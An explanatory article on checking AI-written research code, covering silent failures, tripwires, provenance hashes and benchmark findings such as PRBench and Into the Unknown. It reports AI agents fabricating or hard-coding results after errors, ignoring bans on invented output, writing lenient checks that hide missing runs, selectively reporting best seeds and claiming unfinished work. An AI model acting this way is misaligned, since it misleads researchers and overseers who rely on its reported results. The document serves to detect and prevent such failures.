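# Verifying AI-written research code: tripwires, provenance checks and variance tests

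## What silent failures are and how often they occur

Research code is the software that turns data or simulations into the numbers in a scientific paper. AI systems now write much of it and increasingly run it. Verifying this code means checking whether the reported numbers come from the stated data, by the stated procedure, in the stated run. Mistakes like a misplaced minus sign spoiled results before language models existed. But a person who writes an analysis by hand sees it break, fixes it and tends to remember which parts were unreliable, while someone who receives a finished analysis from an AI system sees none of this.

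The systems at issue are mostly agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it, read the output and continue without a person approving each step. Some agents only do the coding. Others combine the idea, the code, the experiments, the analysis and the manuscript in a single loop, as described in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). Every file that a run reads or writes is an artifact, such as data, code, logs, result tables and figures. Many runs also depend on a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. A researcher can reuse the seed to repeat a run exactly or change it to vary the run. Readers of the final paper often get only some of this material. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined in detail, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

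A silent failure occurs when code finishes without an error but its output is not the result it is presented as. The definition applies regardless of intent, so a program that averages the wrong column and one that prints invented averages both fail silently, and a reader of the table cannot tell which happened. The checks researchers use against silent failures target mistakes and shortcuts. Catching a system built to defeat those checks would be a different and harder problem.

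A silent failure is worse than a crash. A program that crashes leaves no result to cite, and its error message usually names the line where the trouble began, so the problem takes perhaps an afternoon to fix. A plausible wrong number does no harm on the day it appears, but researchers then use it in tables, in comparisons with earlier work and in choosing the next experiment. A wildly wrong number, such as a success rate of 140%, is nearly as safe as a crash because any reader will notice it, so the dangerous values are those within the expected range.

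Many silent failures occur because code was written to avoid crashing. Programmers often wrap a fragile step in an instruction like "try this, and if it fails, do that instead". This is sensible for a shopping site that shows a grey square when a product photo is missing. In research code, it can create a silent fallback, where the code replaces the result of a failed step with a default, cached or invented value and carries on. A missing measurement might be replaced with a zero, last week's file or a random number, which every later step then uses as data.

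### The controller study

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a new controller, a program that steers a simulated machine, succeeds more often than an older one, the baseline. The group has recorded 2,000 start conditions, each a combination of position, speed and load. It reserves these for testing, and training uses others that the simulator generates. The group then asks an agent to write and run the comparison.

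The agent's code should load the 2,000 start conditions and train both the new controller and the baseline ten times, with ten different seeds, because training involves chance and a single run might be lucky. Next, the code tests each of the 20 trained controllers on 200 episodes. An episode is one attempt that ends in success or failure. For each episode, the code draws a start condition at random from the 2,000, with replacement, so the same condition can come up twice. It writes one row per episode, or 4,000 rows in total, and uses them to compute a success rate for each seed. For both the new controller and the baseline, it reports the mean of the ten rates and their standard deviation, which measures how much the rates vary between seeds.

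The group therefore receives two means and two standard deviations. If it expects success rates of around 80%, any program that returns two means near that figure, with the new controller slightly ahead, will look finished.

### Six kinds of failure

Data can go missing without anybody noticing. If 400 of the 2,000 records have no speed value and the loading step drops incomplete records without a message, the rest of the code runs as before. Because the episodes draw start conditions with replacement, the program still produces 4,000 rows from the remaining 1,600. The damage is slight if the gaps arose at random, but considerable if the speed sensor tended to fail in difficult starts. With 90% success on the 1,600 easier starts and 50% on the 400 hard ones, the true rate is 82%, but the program reports about 90%. Code can also replace data entirely. If the file path is wrong and the code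 has a silent fallback, the program may generate 2,000 start conditions from a formula instead of using the recorded ones.

An agent can also replace the stated procedure with a shortcut. Training is slow, so the agent's code trains each controller once and then tests it under ten seeds. The output still contains ten success rates per controller, but their standard deviation now reflects only random differences in start conditions. It leaves out the variation that comes from training, which was the reason for using ten seeds.

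Real cases of this come from PRBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which agents had to reproduce the computations of published physics papers. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, describe a task that called for a model of the atomic nucleus in which the particles move in a field that depends on their own density. The agent instead solved a simpler equation with a fixed field. Its binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably accurate, but its energies for single particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of half a million. Checking only the binding energies would have missed this. Coding mistakes have the same effect as shortcuts, because the code again runs a different procedure from the stated one. In another PRBench task, the code left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which shifted a light pulse by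 500 femtoseconds and reduced the intensities in the output window to almost zero.

Sometimes a reported number doesn't come from the experiment at all. The code for the controller study could write its 4,000 rows without running the simulator, by marking each episode a success with probability 0.84 for the new controller and 0.79 for the baseline. It could also skip the rows and print four values typed into the script. Either way, the result is a fabricated number, meaning a reported value that the stated data and procedure did not produce, regardless of intent.

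Test data leak into training when the cases meant to test a controller are also used to develop it. The code can do this directly, by training on the 2,000 recorded conditions, or less obviously, by saving a copy of the controller every hour, trying each copy on those conditions and keeping the one that does best. Each success rate is still a true measurement, but the table overstates how well the controller would do from new starting conditions.

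Selection can mislead even when every run is sound. Suppose the agent trains the new controller with 20 seeds and reports the best ten, but trains the baseline with only ten and reports them all. If success rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, reporting only the better half raises the new controller's mean by about 3 points without any improvement in the controller. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a real case study, InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned the selection only in passing or left it out. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation removed the selection that its rules did not allow.

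The last kind of failure is a misattributed number, which some run did compute but the paper reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, the agent tries out the baseline for a few minutes before the main experiment and saves the result, and the script that builds the table later reads that file instead of the final one. The baseline's 71% is then a real success rate, but for a half-trained baseline. Misattribution may be the most common fault in unsupported numbers, since it accounts for roughly four in five of those that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in a hand-labelled sample.

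These kinds of failure can overlap. For example, a fallback that fills lost records with random draws both replaces data and simulates part of the result. In all these kinds, the final table has the right shape and the program reports no error.

### How a failing step becomes a finished result

PRBench gives the clearest account of how an agent ends up fabricating a file when its simulation gets stuck. The benchmark has 30 tasks from 11 subfields of physics, each of which involves reproducing a paper. Experts at Peking University first reproduced every paper themselves, so correct output files existed. The agents received the paper and the instructions but not those files, and worked in an isolated environment. Qiu and colleagues tested six combinations of language model and agent software, three times per task, and then examined where the work went wrong.

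The same sequence occurred in several tasks. The agent writes plausible simulation code, but the code hits an error, fails to converge or runs too slowly. Without tracking down the cause, the agent produces the required output files by other means, such as a simplified formula, a curve fitted by hand or values written directly into the script. The files have the right names, columns and number format, so the final output alone gives little reason for suspicion.

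One of these tasks involved the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating the states of long chains of interacting quantum particles. The method builds up the chain in a warm-up phase and then sweeps back and forth along it, improving the solution at each pass. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but its sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up, and the scripts that made the figures bypassed the simulation. They drew exponential decay curves from constants that the agent had typed in, although the task instructions explicitly forbade hard-coded output. The resulting data were wrong by orders of magnitude in several key figures.

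No combination of agent software and model completed a single task to the benchmark's standard, which required more than 90% on every dimension. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex software with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions and delivering the requested files, 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the correctness of its code and 21% for the accuracy of its data. Fabrication explains only part of this shortfall, and Qiu and colleagues give no rate for it. They describe errors in translating formulas into code as the most pervasive problem, and note that these errors often do not halt the program with an error message. An agent that relies on error messages to find its mistakes then gets no warning. In the traces they read, agents almost never worked backwards from an odd result to its cause.

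A much smaller test isolates the step in which a visible error becomes a silent one. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, described it in "AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse", published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. A short Python program loads a table and tries to add 1 to a column that the table does not contain. Python stops with an error that names the missing column. Twiss gave this error to several OpenAI models, ten times each, and asked for repaired code without commentary. Changing the code cannot fix the problem, because the fault is in the data. GPT-4, from March 2023, mostly pointed to the missing column or added code that would report it. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, printed the list of available columns in nine of the ten trials so that the user could check it. GPT-5, from August 2025, returned code that ran every time, but the code added 1 to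 each row's number and stored the result as if it were the requested quantity.

The equivalent in the controller study would be to fill in each missing speed with the record's position in the file. The simulator would accept these values, and the run would still produce its 4,000 rows on time.

The test used a single prompt with ten trials per model, and its ban on commentary kept models from objecting in the most natural way. The newest model tested is also more than a year old as of October 2026, and several generations have followed it. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often current agents behave like this. It does show that a model can turn a harmless crash into a silent failure in one step, and that the user's request for working code is enough to prompt it.

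Some silent failures begin without an error message. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent running on the model Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions in two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included them in only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, which took its list of expected runs from the launch script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. They stayed missing because the agent kept relying on the program in later reviews. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of their agents' work records by hand and found lenient checking of this general sort in 58.

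So far there are only guesses about why agents behave this way. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, read a coding agent's logs and saw it generate synthetic results after runtime errors and missing software packages, even under an explicit instruction not to fabricate. They hypothesise that the agent had learned to prioritise complete-looking, error-free output. Twiss similarly guesses that training rewarded code that users accept, and users tend to accept code that runs. Qiu and colleagues suspect instead that the original instructions lose influence as a long session goes on. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, use the label "implementation drift under execution pressure", which covers this behaviour but doesn't explain it. They list it among six recurring failure modes from four attempts to produce machine-learning papers autonomously. Three of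 those attempts broke down during implementation or evaluation.

The guesses suggest different remedies. If instructions fade over a long session, repeating the ban on invented output just before the final step should help. If training has made models more likely in general to produce finished-looking output, repeating the ban would probably help less. None of these studies compared models trained with and without the suspected incentive, so the question remains open. The output checks work the same way under either explanation.

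### Measured rates

The best-known early figure comes from the abstract of *MLR-Bench*, which says that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in 80% of cases. The benchmark contains 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops, but Chen and colleagues ran the experimental stage on only ten, which they chose by hand as suitable. They used one agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in eight of the ten tasks the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. With ten cases, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from roughly 44% to 97%, and it does not account for how the ten tasks might differ from other research work.

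The study is more useful for showing how the failures were found than for its 80% figure, which is outdated as a measure of current agents because Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. Two language models acting as judges found more failures than the human reviewers did. The models could read the code and execution logs along with the paper, while the reviewers mainly read the paper. The reviewers caught some cases because a value made no sense. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

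*Into the Unknown*, from October 2026, is a larger study that uses recent models. Ten scientists, most current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 unsolved problems that follow up on existing papers, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. Nine agents attempted each problem, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, a detailed task description and substantial computing power. It had internet access and no time limit, and after it stopped, the software could relaunch it up to five times to review and improve its work. Submissions took 14 hours on average.

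The grading began with an integrity gate. For each problem, Lee and colleagues listed conditions that any trustworthy submission must meet, such as having numbers that trace to an entry in the logs. The agents saw these conditions in advance. A grading agent running on GPT-6 Astra then read the paper, code and logs and judged each condition four times. A condition passed only if at least three verdicts were favourable, and a paper passed the gate only if it met every condition. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed, all of them from three agents.

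| Model behind the agent | Papers meeting every integrity condition (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of them (of 15) | Share of individual conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
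| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54% |

Failure rates vary so much between agents that the 84% average describes none of them well. The best agent fails about a quarter of the time, and six always fail. Loosening the gate to pass papers that meet at least 90% of the conditions raises the number passing from 21 to 31 but leaves those six agents at zero, so the gate's strictness is not the main reason for these results. Failure rates can also change quickly from one model to the next within a company, as they did between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

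Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. In 90 papers the text did not agree with the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work that it had not completed. (A paper can count in more than one category.) The grading flagged more than twenty papers for using data reserved for the final test (held-out data) during development. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

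A cautious reading of those two papers is that by late 2026 typed-in results are a small part of the problem in this kind of work, and that a check which looks only for them would miss nearly all of the failing papers. Agents may also invent results less often than they did in *MLR-Bench*, where it happened in eight tasks in ten, but the two benchmarks are hard to compare. They used different tasks and judges, and their categories differ, since a claim of work never done might have counted as a faked result in the earlier study.

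The figure of 21 is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues describe the failing papers as not honest, but the gate also rejects claims that the grader cannot verify, so some of these papers may contain correct numbers with bad records. The grader was a single language model, which was also the top-scoring contestant. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company. It ranked the developers' agents in the same order, which is evidence against simple favouritism, but it passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the pass rate, though 30 papers is a small sample for checking either.

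### Why these rates do not carry over to supervised work

In each of these benchmarks, an agent worked alone from the task description to the final files. Most researchers do not use agents this way, so the table above does not give the chance that the next script from Claude or GPT will be wrong.

One difference is how much work is judged at once. A benchmark paper fails if it misses any one of a list of conditions. With 20 conditions and an independent 2% chance of failing each, about a third of papers would fail. (These numbers are invented, but GPT-6 Astra's record shows a similar pattern, with 98% of conditions met and four of 15 papers failing.) A researcher who asks for one loading function and checks it before asking for the next faces the same small risk at each step, but can correct each lapse before building on it.

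Another difference is that an agent in a benchmark has no one to help when it gets stuck. The sequence in PRBench starts when a simulation doesn't converge or a package is missing. An agent working alone can diagnose the problem, report it or work around it, but it still has to produce a complete set of files. A person at the keyboard could often fix the problem in a minute, because they know that the column has a new name or that a coarser simulation would do. Benchmark problems are also deliberately hard, so agents get stuck more often than they would in a routine analysis of clean data.

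Even among unsupervised runs, results depend heavily on the set-up and on what the investigators count, which makes it hard to give a single failure rate for a model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished conference papers, then reviewed the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as producing a paper that tricks its assessor into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. If anything, the agents erred in the other direction, starting with marketable claims and withdrawing them in favour of negative findings. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, yet in *Into the Unknown* none of that model's 15 papers passed the gate. The two findings are compatible, since a paper can contain a misattributed number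 or a mismatch with its code without tricking anyone into a high score, and two papers are a very small sample.

None of this shows that the rate under supervision is low. The benchmark graders opened every file, which ordinary users often don't do. In the controller study, a supervisor might approve each command the agent runs, read the final table carefully and find the planned 4,000 rows. Unless they also counted the records after loading, they would not notice that 400 start conditions were missing, and the group would publish a success rate of about 90% for a controller that succeeds 82% of the time.

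## Tripwire assertions: making the code stop when something is wrong

Counting the start conditions takes one extra line after the loading step:

```python
starts = load_conditions("start_conditions.csv")
assert len(starts) == 2000, f"expected 2,000 start conditions, found {len(starts)}"
```

Python's `assert` statement tests a condition while the program runs. If the condition is false, Python halts the program and prints the message, which here would read "expected 2,000 start conditions, found 1600". The group would learn about the missing speeds before training started, and could then recover them or work with 1,600 records and state this in the paper.

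A tripwire is a check in or around the code that halts the run when a required condition is false. The error message should name the violated condition and give the expected and actual values. If it only says "Data check failed", a person has to search for the cause, and an agent may change whatever makes the message go away.

The `assert` statement is too fragile for the checks that matter most. Python drops every `assert` when someone starts it with the `-O` option, which is meant for faster production runs, and it prints nothing about the missing checks. A failed `assert` also raises an ordinary exception, which is exactly what a silent fallback catches. Suppose the agent has wrapped the two lines above in an instruction to use generated data if anything goes wrong. The tripwire fires, the fallback catches the exception, and the run continues with generated data. Critical checks should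 therefore raise an exception of their own:

```python
class Tripwire(BaseException):
    pass

def require(condition, message):
    if not condition:
        raise Tripwire(message)
```

The `-O` option has no effect on this function. Python's usual catch-all handler, `except Exception`, does not catch exceptions that inherit directly from `BaseException`. A bare `except:` does catch them, so the group should ban bare handlers from the code.

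### Run-time checks for the controller study

The loading step needs two checks, because the file can be wrong and so can the code that reads it.

```python
raw = Path("start_conditions.csv").read_bytes()
require(hashlib.sha256(raw).hexdigest() == EXPECTED_HASH,
        "start_conditions.csv differs from the recorded file")
starts = load_conditions(raw)
require(len(starts) == 2000,
        f"expected 2,000 start conditions, found {len(starts)}")
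```

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The group computes and stores the hash once, when it finishes recording. The first check then stops any run that uses an edited file, an older version or a generated substitute, even if that substitute has 2,000 rows. The hash check can't detect whether the loading code drops records afterwards, so the count is still necessary. The loader receives the same bytes that passed the check, which prevents it from opening some other file.

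Training needs its own checks. Suppose each training run takes about 40 minutes, and the training code returns the trained controller and a list of the start conditions it used.

```python
def as_set(table):
    columns = table[["position", "speed", "load"]].round(6)
    return set(columns.itertuples(index=False, name=None))

for kind, seed in product(["new", "baseline"], range(10)):
    began = time.monotonic()
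    controller, used = train(kind, seed)
    minutes = (time.monotonic() - began) / 60
    require(minutes >= 15, f"{kind}, seed {seed}: trained for {minutes:.1f} minutes")
    require(len(used) > 0, f"{kind}, seed {seed}: no training conditions recorded")
    shared = as_set(used) & as_set(starts)
    require(not shared, f"{kind}, seed {seed}: {len(shared)} test conditions in training")
```

The minimum time catches code that trains each controller once and tests it under ten seeds, because nine of the ten calls would return almost immediately. It would also catch code that loads a controller saved from an earlier run. The threshold is well below 40 minutes so that a somewhat faster machine does not trigger it. The last check fails if any test condition was also used in training. The check before it requires the list of training conditions to be non-empty, because if the training code never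 recorded its conditions, the empty list would always pass the overlap check.

When the episodes are finished, the results file should contain exactly the planned rows.

```python
planned = set(product(["new", "baseline"], range(10), range(200)))
found = list(results[["controller", "seed", "episode"]]
             .itertuples(index=False, name=None))
require(len(found) == 4000 and set(found) == planned,
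        f"{len(found)} rows, {len(set(found))} unique, "
        f"{len(planned - set(found))} planned episodes missing")
require(results["success"].isin([0, 1]).all(),
        "success contains values other than 0 and 1")
```

Checking only that the file has 4,000 rows would miss a file in which one seed appears twice and another is missing. The code therefore compares the rows with a list of every planned combination of the two controllers, ten seeds and 200 episodes. The list must not come from the script that ran the experiment. The checking program in *Into the Unknown* got its list that way and missed four absent experiments. The check on the success values catches missing entries as well as invalid ones. Pandas, the library most Python users choose for tables, skips missing values when it computes a mean, so episodes in which the simulator broke down would otherwise drop out of the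 success rate unnoticed.

Each step should also check that the previous one wrote its output file. Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, used GPT-4o and several open models, all now old, to automate machine learning for small devices. Some of the generated scripts analysed a data set, printed a success message and gave the path of an output file that they had never written. The next step then failed when it tried to open the file. If an earlier run had left a file with the same name, the next step would have read the old data without raising an error. A useful check therefore tests that the file exists, isn't empty and has a time stamp later than the start of the run.

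These checks add seconds to a job with more than 13 hours of training. Halting late wastes more time, so quick checks should run as early as possible. The code should also save each seed's results as soon as that seed finishes, so that a failure in the twentieth training run doesn't waste the other nineteen.

### Checks on the code before it runs

Some faults are visible in the program text. Before Python runs a script, it converts the text into a syntax tree, in which each assignment, function call and exception handler is a separate node. Another program can build the same tree and search it without running the script. A search of the tree for calls that generate random numbers won't match comments about them, as a plain text search might. The short program below looks for three patterns.

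```python
METRICS = {"success_rate", "mean_success", "std_success"}

def inspect(path, may_use_random=False):
    problems = []
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        name = getattr(node, "attr", None) or getattr(node, "id", None)
        if name == "random" and not may_use_random:
            problems.append((node.lineno, "random numbers outside a permitted module"))
        if isinstance(node, ast.Assign) and isinstance(node.value, ast.Constant):
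            if any(getattr(t, "id", None) in METRICS for t in node.targets):
                problems.append((node.lineno, "constant assigned to a metric"))
        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
            if not any(isinstance(n, ast.Raise) for n in ast.walk(node)):
                problems.append((node.lineno, "handler continues after an error"))
    return problems
```

The controller study uses random numbers to draw start conditions and to train, so the group permits them in the files for those two jobs. The file that writes the result rows and the file that builds the table don't need them, and a random-number call there might be marking episodes as successes with probability 0.84. The search for constants catches a line such as `mean_success = 0.84`. The search for error handlers flags any that don't raise the error again, including those that return a default value.

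An agent can get past this checker by accident. The line `from numpy.random import normal` imports a random-number generator under a name that the search doesn't look for. The checker can also miss a constant in a list, a settings file or a variable called `result2`. Longer rule lists catch some of these cases, but a static check can only recognise patterns its author wrote down.

Static checks also flag sound code. A program may set `success_rate = 0` before it starts adding up, and some error handlers correctly let the program continue. For example, climate researchers at the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany built an agent system that searches papers and analyses climate data. When its ranking service fails, the system falls back to a simpler ranking of search results, which changes the order of the papers but not the data behind the reported numbers. The usual solution is for a person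 to approve exceptions to a check and record the reasons in a list that the agent can't edit.

The same system has a static checker that inspects every block of code before it runs. Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues (2026) say in *CMIP-Forge* that they added it because prompt instructions did not prevent code that ran without errors but made no physical sense. Its main rule against fabrication relies on variable names. If a variable such as `awi_tos`, named after a climate model and its sea-surface temperature, gets its values from a random-number generator, the checker raises a critical alarm and the code does not run. Another rule blocks edge-detection filters borrowed from image processing, because they measure change per grid cell rather than per kilometre. The checker only warns about averages over latitude and longitude that lack area weights.

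This difference in severity is sensible. Legitimate code almost never fills a climate model's temperature field with random numbers, so blocking that pattern will rarely stop valid work. Unweighted averages are legitimate on some grids, so a rule that blocked them would stop sound analyses. However, the naming rule would miss the same random numbers in a variable called `data`.

### The Earth-science incidents

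The rule against random numbers came from real incidents. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents from four agent systems that they built and operated between 2023 and 2026. In one, after a download failed, agents filled variables named like model output with random numbers. In another, every route to a cloud archive failed, the last one at a page that required payment, and the run continued with invented fields until a person read the final answer. The checker now makes a hard stop when it finds random numbers presented as model output, and Kuznetsov and colleagues report that this rule has been triggered in practice.

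They also banned synthetic fallbacks. During early development, they had found stand-in climate averages and invented lookup tables that the system presented with high confidence. It cited real data sets, but none of the values came from them. A tool that cannot reach its source must now return an explicit failure that identifies what is missing. This tripwire applies to a single tool, so the rest of the system can continue, but only with a visible gap.

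Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from the catalogue, which contains incidents that the group happened to document. It is more useful as a list of conditions that someone should have tested. One system looked up temperatures on a global grid whose longitudes ran from 0 to 360 degrees, but it used the longitude the user supplied, which was negative for places in the Western Hemisphere. The lookup took the nearest cell, which for every negative value lay near the prime meridian. For about 14 months, the system answered questions about the Americas with plausible temperatures from the wrong continent, without crashing. A check that the chosen cell was within one grid spacing of the requested point would have stopped the first such query.

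Another system cached downloaded files by variable, years and region, but not by months. When it later received a request for the whole year, it returned a file that covered only June to August, and that file became the observational baseline for comparing several climate models. The request was correct, so a tripwire would need to check the loaded data by counting the months, as the controller study counts its start conditions.

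Some of the run-time assertions the group recommends are specific to physics. When code moves rainfall from one grid to another, the total water should stay the same to within a stated tolerance. The number of missing values should not grow during a calculation, and temperatures should stay within physical bounds. These checks require knowledge of the subject, but they stay valid from one analysis to the next, so a research group can write them once and reuse them.

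Such a check would have missed some other errors. One pipeline calculated climate change by subtracting observation-based data from a climate model's future output, so the result also included the model's own bias. The usual method is to subtract the same model's historical simulation instead. Both data sets in the pipeline were correct and had the right units and dimensions. An outside reviewer caught the error. To write a tripwire for it, someone would have to label every data set with its type and list which types an analysis may compare.

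### Exact checks and learned checks

The tripwires so far differ in how certain their conditions are. The plan fixes the number of result rows at 4,000, so a file with 3,990 is wrong. The 15-minute minimum training time is less certain because the group inferred it from earlier runs, and a valid run on a faster computer might take less time.

SilentGuard, a system that deals with API faults, uses this distinction to decide what happens when a check fails. APIs are the interfaces through which programs request data from online services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs and found that 11 of them returned a wrong result with a success code when a request contained at least one of the plausible mistakes tested. Most of the 11 ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and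 returned the count for the whole collection, which in the worst case was 691 times too large.

Suppose the controller group keeps its records in an online catalogue, and the agent asks how many have a speed above 20 and a load above 5. The correct answer is 260. The agent misspells the name of the load filter, the service ignores it, and the reply is 700, the number of records with a speed above 20. Nothing in the reply looks wrong. SilentGuard then sends two more queries and tests what Dip and colleagues call the count identity:

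N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

N is the count the service returns, A is the condition on speed and B is the condition on load. A working service would return 260, 440 and 700, which satisfy the identity. The faulty one ignores the load filter in both forms and returns 700 each time, so the first two counts add up to 1,400 instead of 700. If a query has more conditions, SilentGuard repeats the test for each one. The check doesn't require knowing the correct count, because the identity holds whatever that count is.

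The identity is exact, but it assumes that every record either meets a condition or fails it, and a record with no speed may do neither. If 400 of the 2,000 records lack a speed, the counts for "above 20" and "not above 20" add up to 1,600, and the check fires even though the service has counted correctly. Dip and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which a third query for missing values would remove. In the controller study, the false alarm would have revealed the 400 incomplete records.

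A learned check comes from examples. If a field has been positive in every correct reply so far, the system adopts "this field is positive" as a rule. The rule may be wrong, so SilentGuard estimates how often it will raise a false alarm:

estimated false-alarm rate = 1 / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of clean examples on which the rule has held. The formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every false-alarm rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n examples without an alarm, the expected rate is 1/(n + 2), which is 50% with no examples, 10% after eight and 1% after 98. For an exact check, n counts as infinite, so the estimate is zero.

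SilentGuard repeats a failed call once. If the result fails again, the system withholds it from the agent when the estimate is 1% or below, and passes it on with a warning when the estimate is higher. In the experiments, no learned check had enough examples to bring its estimate down to 1%, so after a second failure SilentGuard withheld the result if the check was exact and added a warning if it was learned.

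For the minimum training time, the same formula estimates a false-alarm rate of 1/5, or 20%, after three trial runs, so under SilentGuard's rule the check would only warn. But the formula ignores how wide the margin is, and a 15-minute limit for a job that took 40 minutes in every trial is less likely to raise a false alarm than that estimate suggests. Halting would also cause little delay, since a person can see within a minute whether the new machine is faster or the training never happened.

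### Why halting works better than warning

Dip and colleagues compared several responses to a failed check. Their agents had to count records in a catalogue of 400 under two or three conditions. The service they queried had a planted fault that repeating the query did not fix. The table gives the percentage of these faulty runs in which the agent reported a wrong count. The first results column averages seven open models, and the other three each cover a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

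| Response to a failed check | Open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warn the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Accept only checked counts, but leave the failed one visible | 8.8 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 36.1 |
| Withhold the failed count (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

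A warning alone made little difference for most models. The agents had detected the warning, since their stated confidence fell sharply and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it, but they gave the number anyway. Sol was the exception and acted on most warnings. The other models did better when the prompt allowed them to give no number, but the effect varied too much between models to be reliable.

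Leaving the failed count visible caused a different problem. The open models often sent new queries until one passed the check, then reported that count, which was correct but answered a different question. For research code, this suggests that a halt should also keep later steps from using the rejected output. If the tripwire fires but `results.csv` stays in the folder, an agent told to finish the table may well use it.

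SilentGuard avoided wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. Correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4% for the open models, while performance on fault-free tasks was unchanged at 84.9%. That is a good trade for research, because a wrong number can invalidate a paper, while a missing one delays the work by a day. Dip and colleagues also tried a version that repaired failed counts by another method, which turns the tripwire into a silent fallback. On six new types of fault, this version returned more correct counts than SilentGuard (79 against 41 out of 216 tasks), but 49 of its repairs were wrong and were marked as verified.

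The 1.7% applies to faults that the count identity can detect. On the six new types of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of these faults produce wrong counts that still add up, as when a service matches word stems instead of whole words. With real public APIs and documentation that had one wrong filter name, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. A much simpler check, which compared the filter names in each request with the service's published list, did equally well at 21.0%. The team also designed most of the tests itself and could not release the logs for the GPT-5.6 runs. But withholding worked better than warning with all seven open models and all three versions of GPT-5.6, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to other kinds of check.

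### True conditions that miss the fault

A tripwire can pass when the result is wrong if its condition doesn't cover the error. One of the Earth-science systems checked that a request's start date lay within the available data but did not check the end date, so a request that ran into the future passed. The system returned a shortened series, reported full coverage with high confidence and stored the file under the full range of dates, so later requests returned the same incomplete series. In the controller study, a file of simulated coin flips passes every check on row numbers and success values.

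The overlap check is especially easy to get wrong because it depends on what counts as the same case. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, software researcher Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes using an AI agent to develop a system that names songs by the band Goose during live shows. He told the agent to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. The system's classifier was learning to judge whether two recordings were performances of the same song, so each row of its data was a pair of recordings. The agent split these pairs at random. No pair appeared in both sets, but performance A could be paired with B in training and with C in testing, so the classifier could be tested on a performance it had already seen. Its test results got worse once the data was split correctly.

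A check for shared rows would have passed this split. The right check compares performances:

```python
shared = performances(train_pairs) & performances(test_pairs)
require(not shared, f"{len(shared)} performances in both training and test data")
```

The controller study has a similar gap. Its overlap check covers only the conditions used for training, so it misses any trials in which the agent runs saved copies of the controller on the test conditions. To catch these trials, the group would have to record every use of the 2,000 start conditions before the final test.

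### Rules that exist only in writing

After the failures of his first attempt, which he calls a notebook, Meiklejohn began a second one under a written method. The research had turned to improvisation, and the first notebook had treated the first and last ninety seconds of each track as composed music and the rest as the jam. A detector built on this rule failed on recordings not used to develop it, because it misclassified changes within composed passages as improvisation. Meiklejohn explicitly rejected the rule in the new method, but the first code written under that method used the ninety-second cutoff again, and later analyses reused the resulting measurements.

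The second notebook also reserved five songs, with 25 recordings at the time, for one final test. Only a label in a data file protected them, and analyses opened 22 of the recordings while the program was still choosing its method. Meiklejohn (2026) adds in *Science at LLM Speed* that he had put two draft posts online and sent listening exercises to friends based on this work before he abandoned it. He later found 1,120 files from the two notebooks in a shared storage folder. A later notebook had loaded 131 of them, though removing them barely changed its results.

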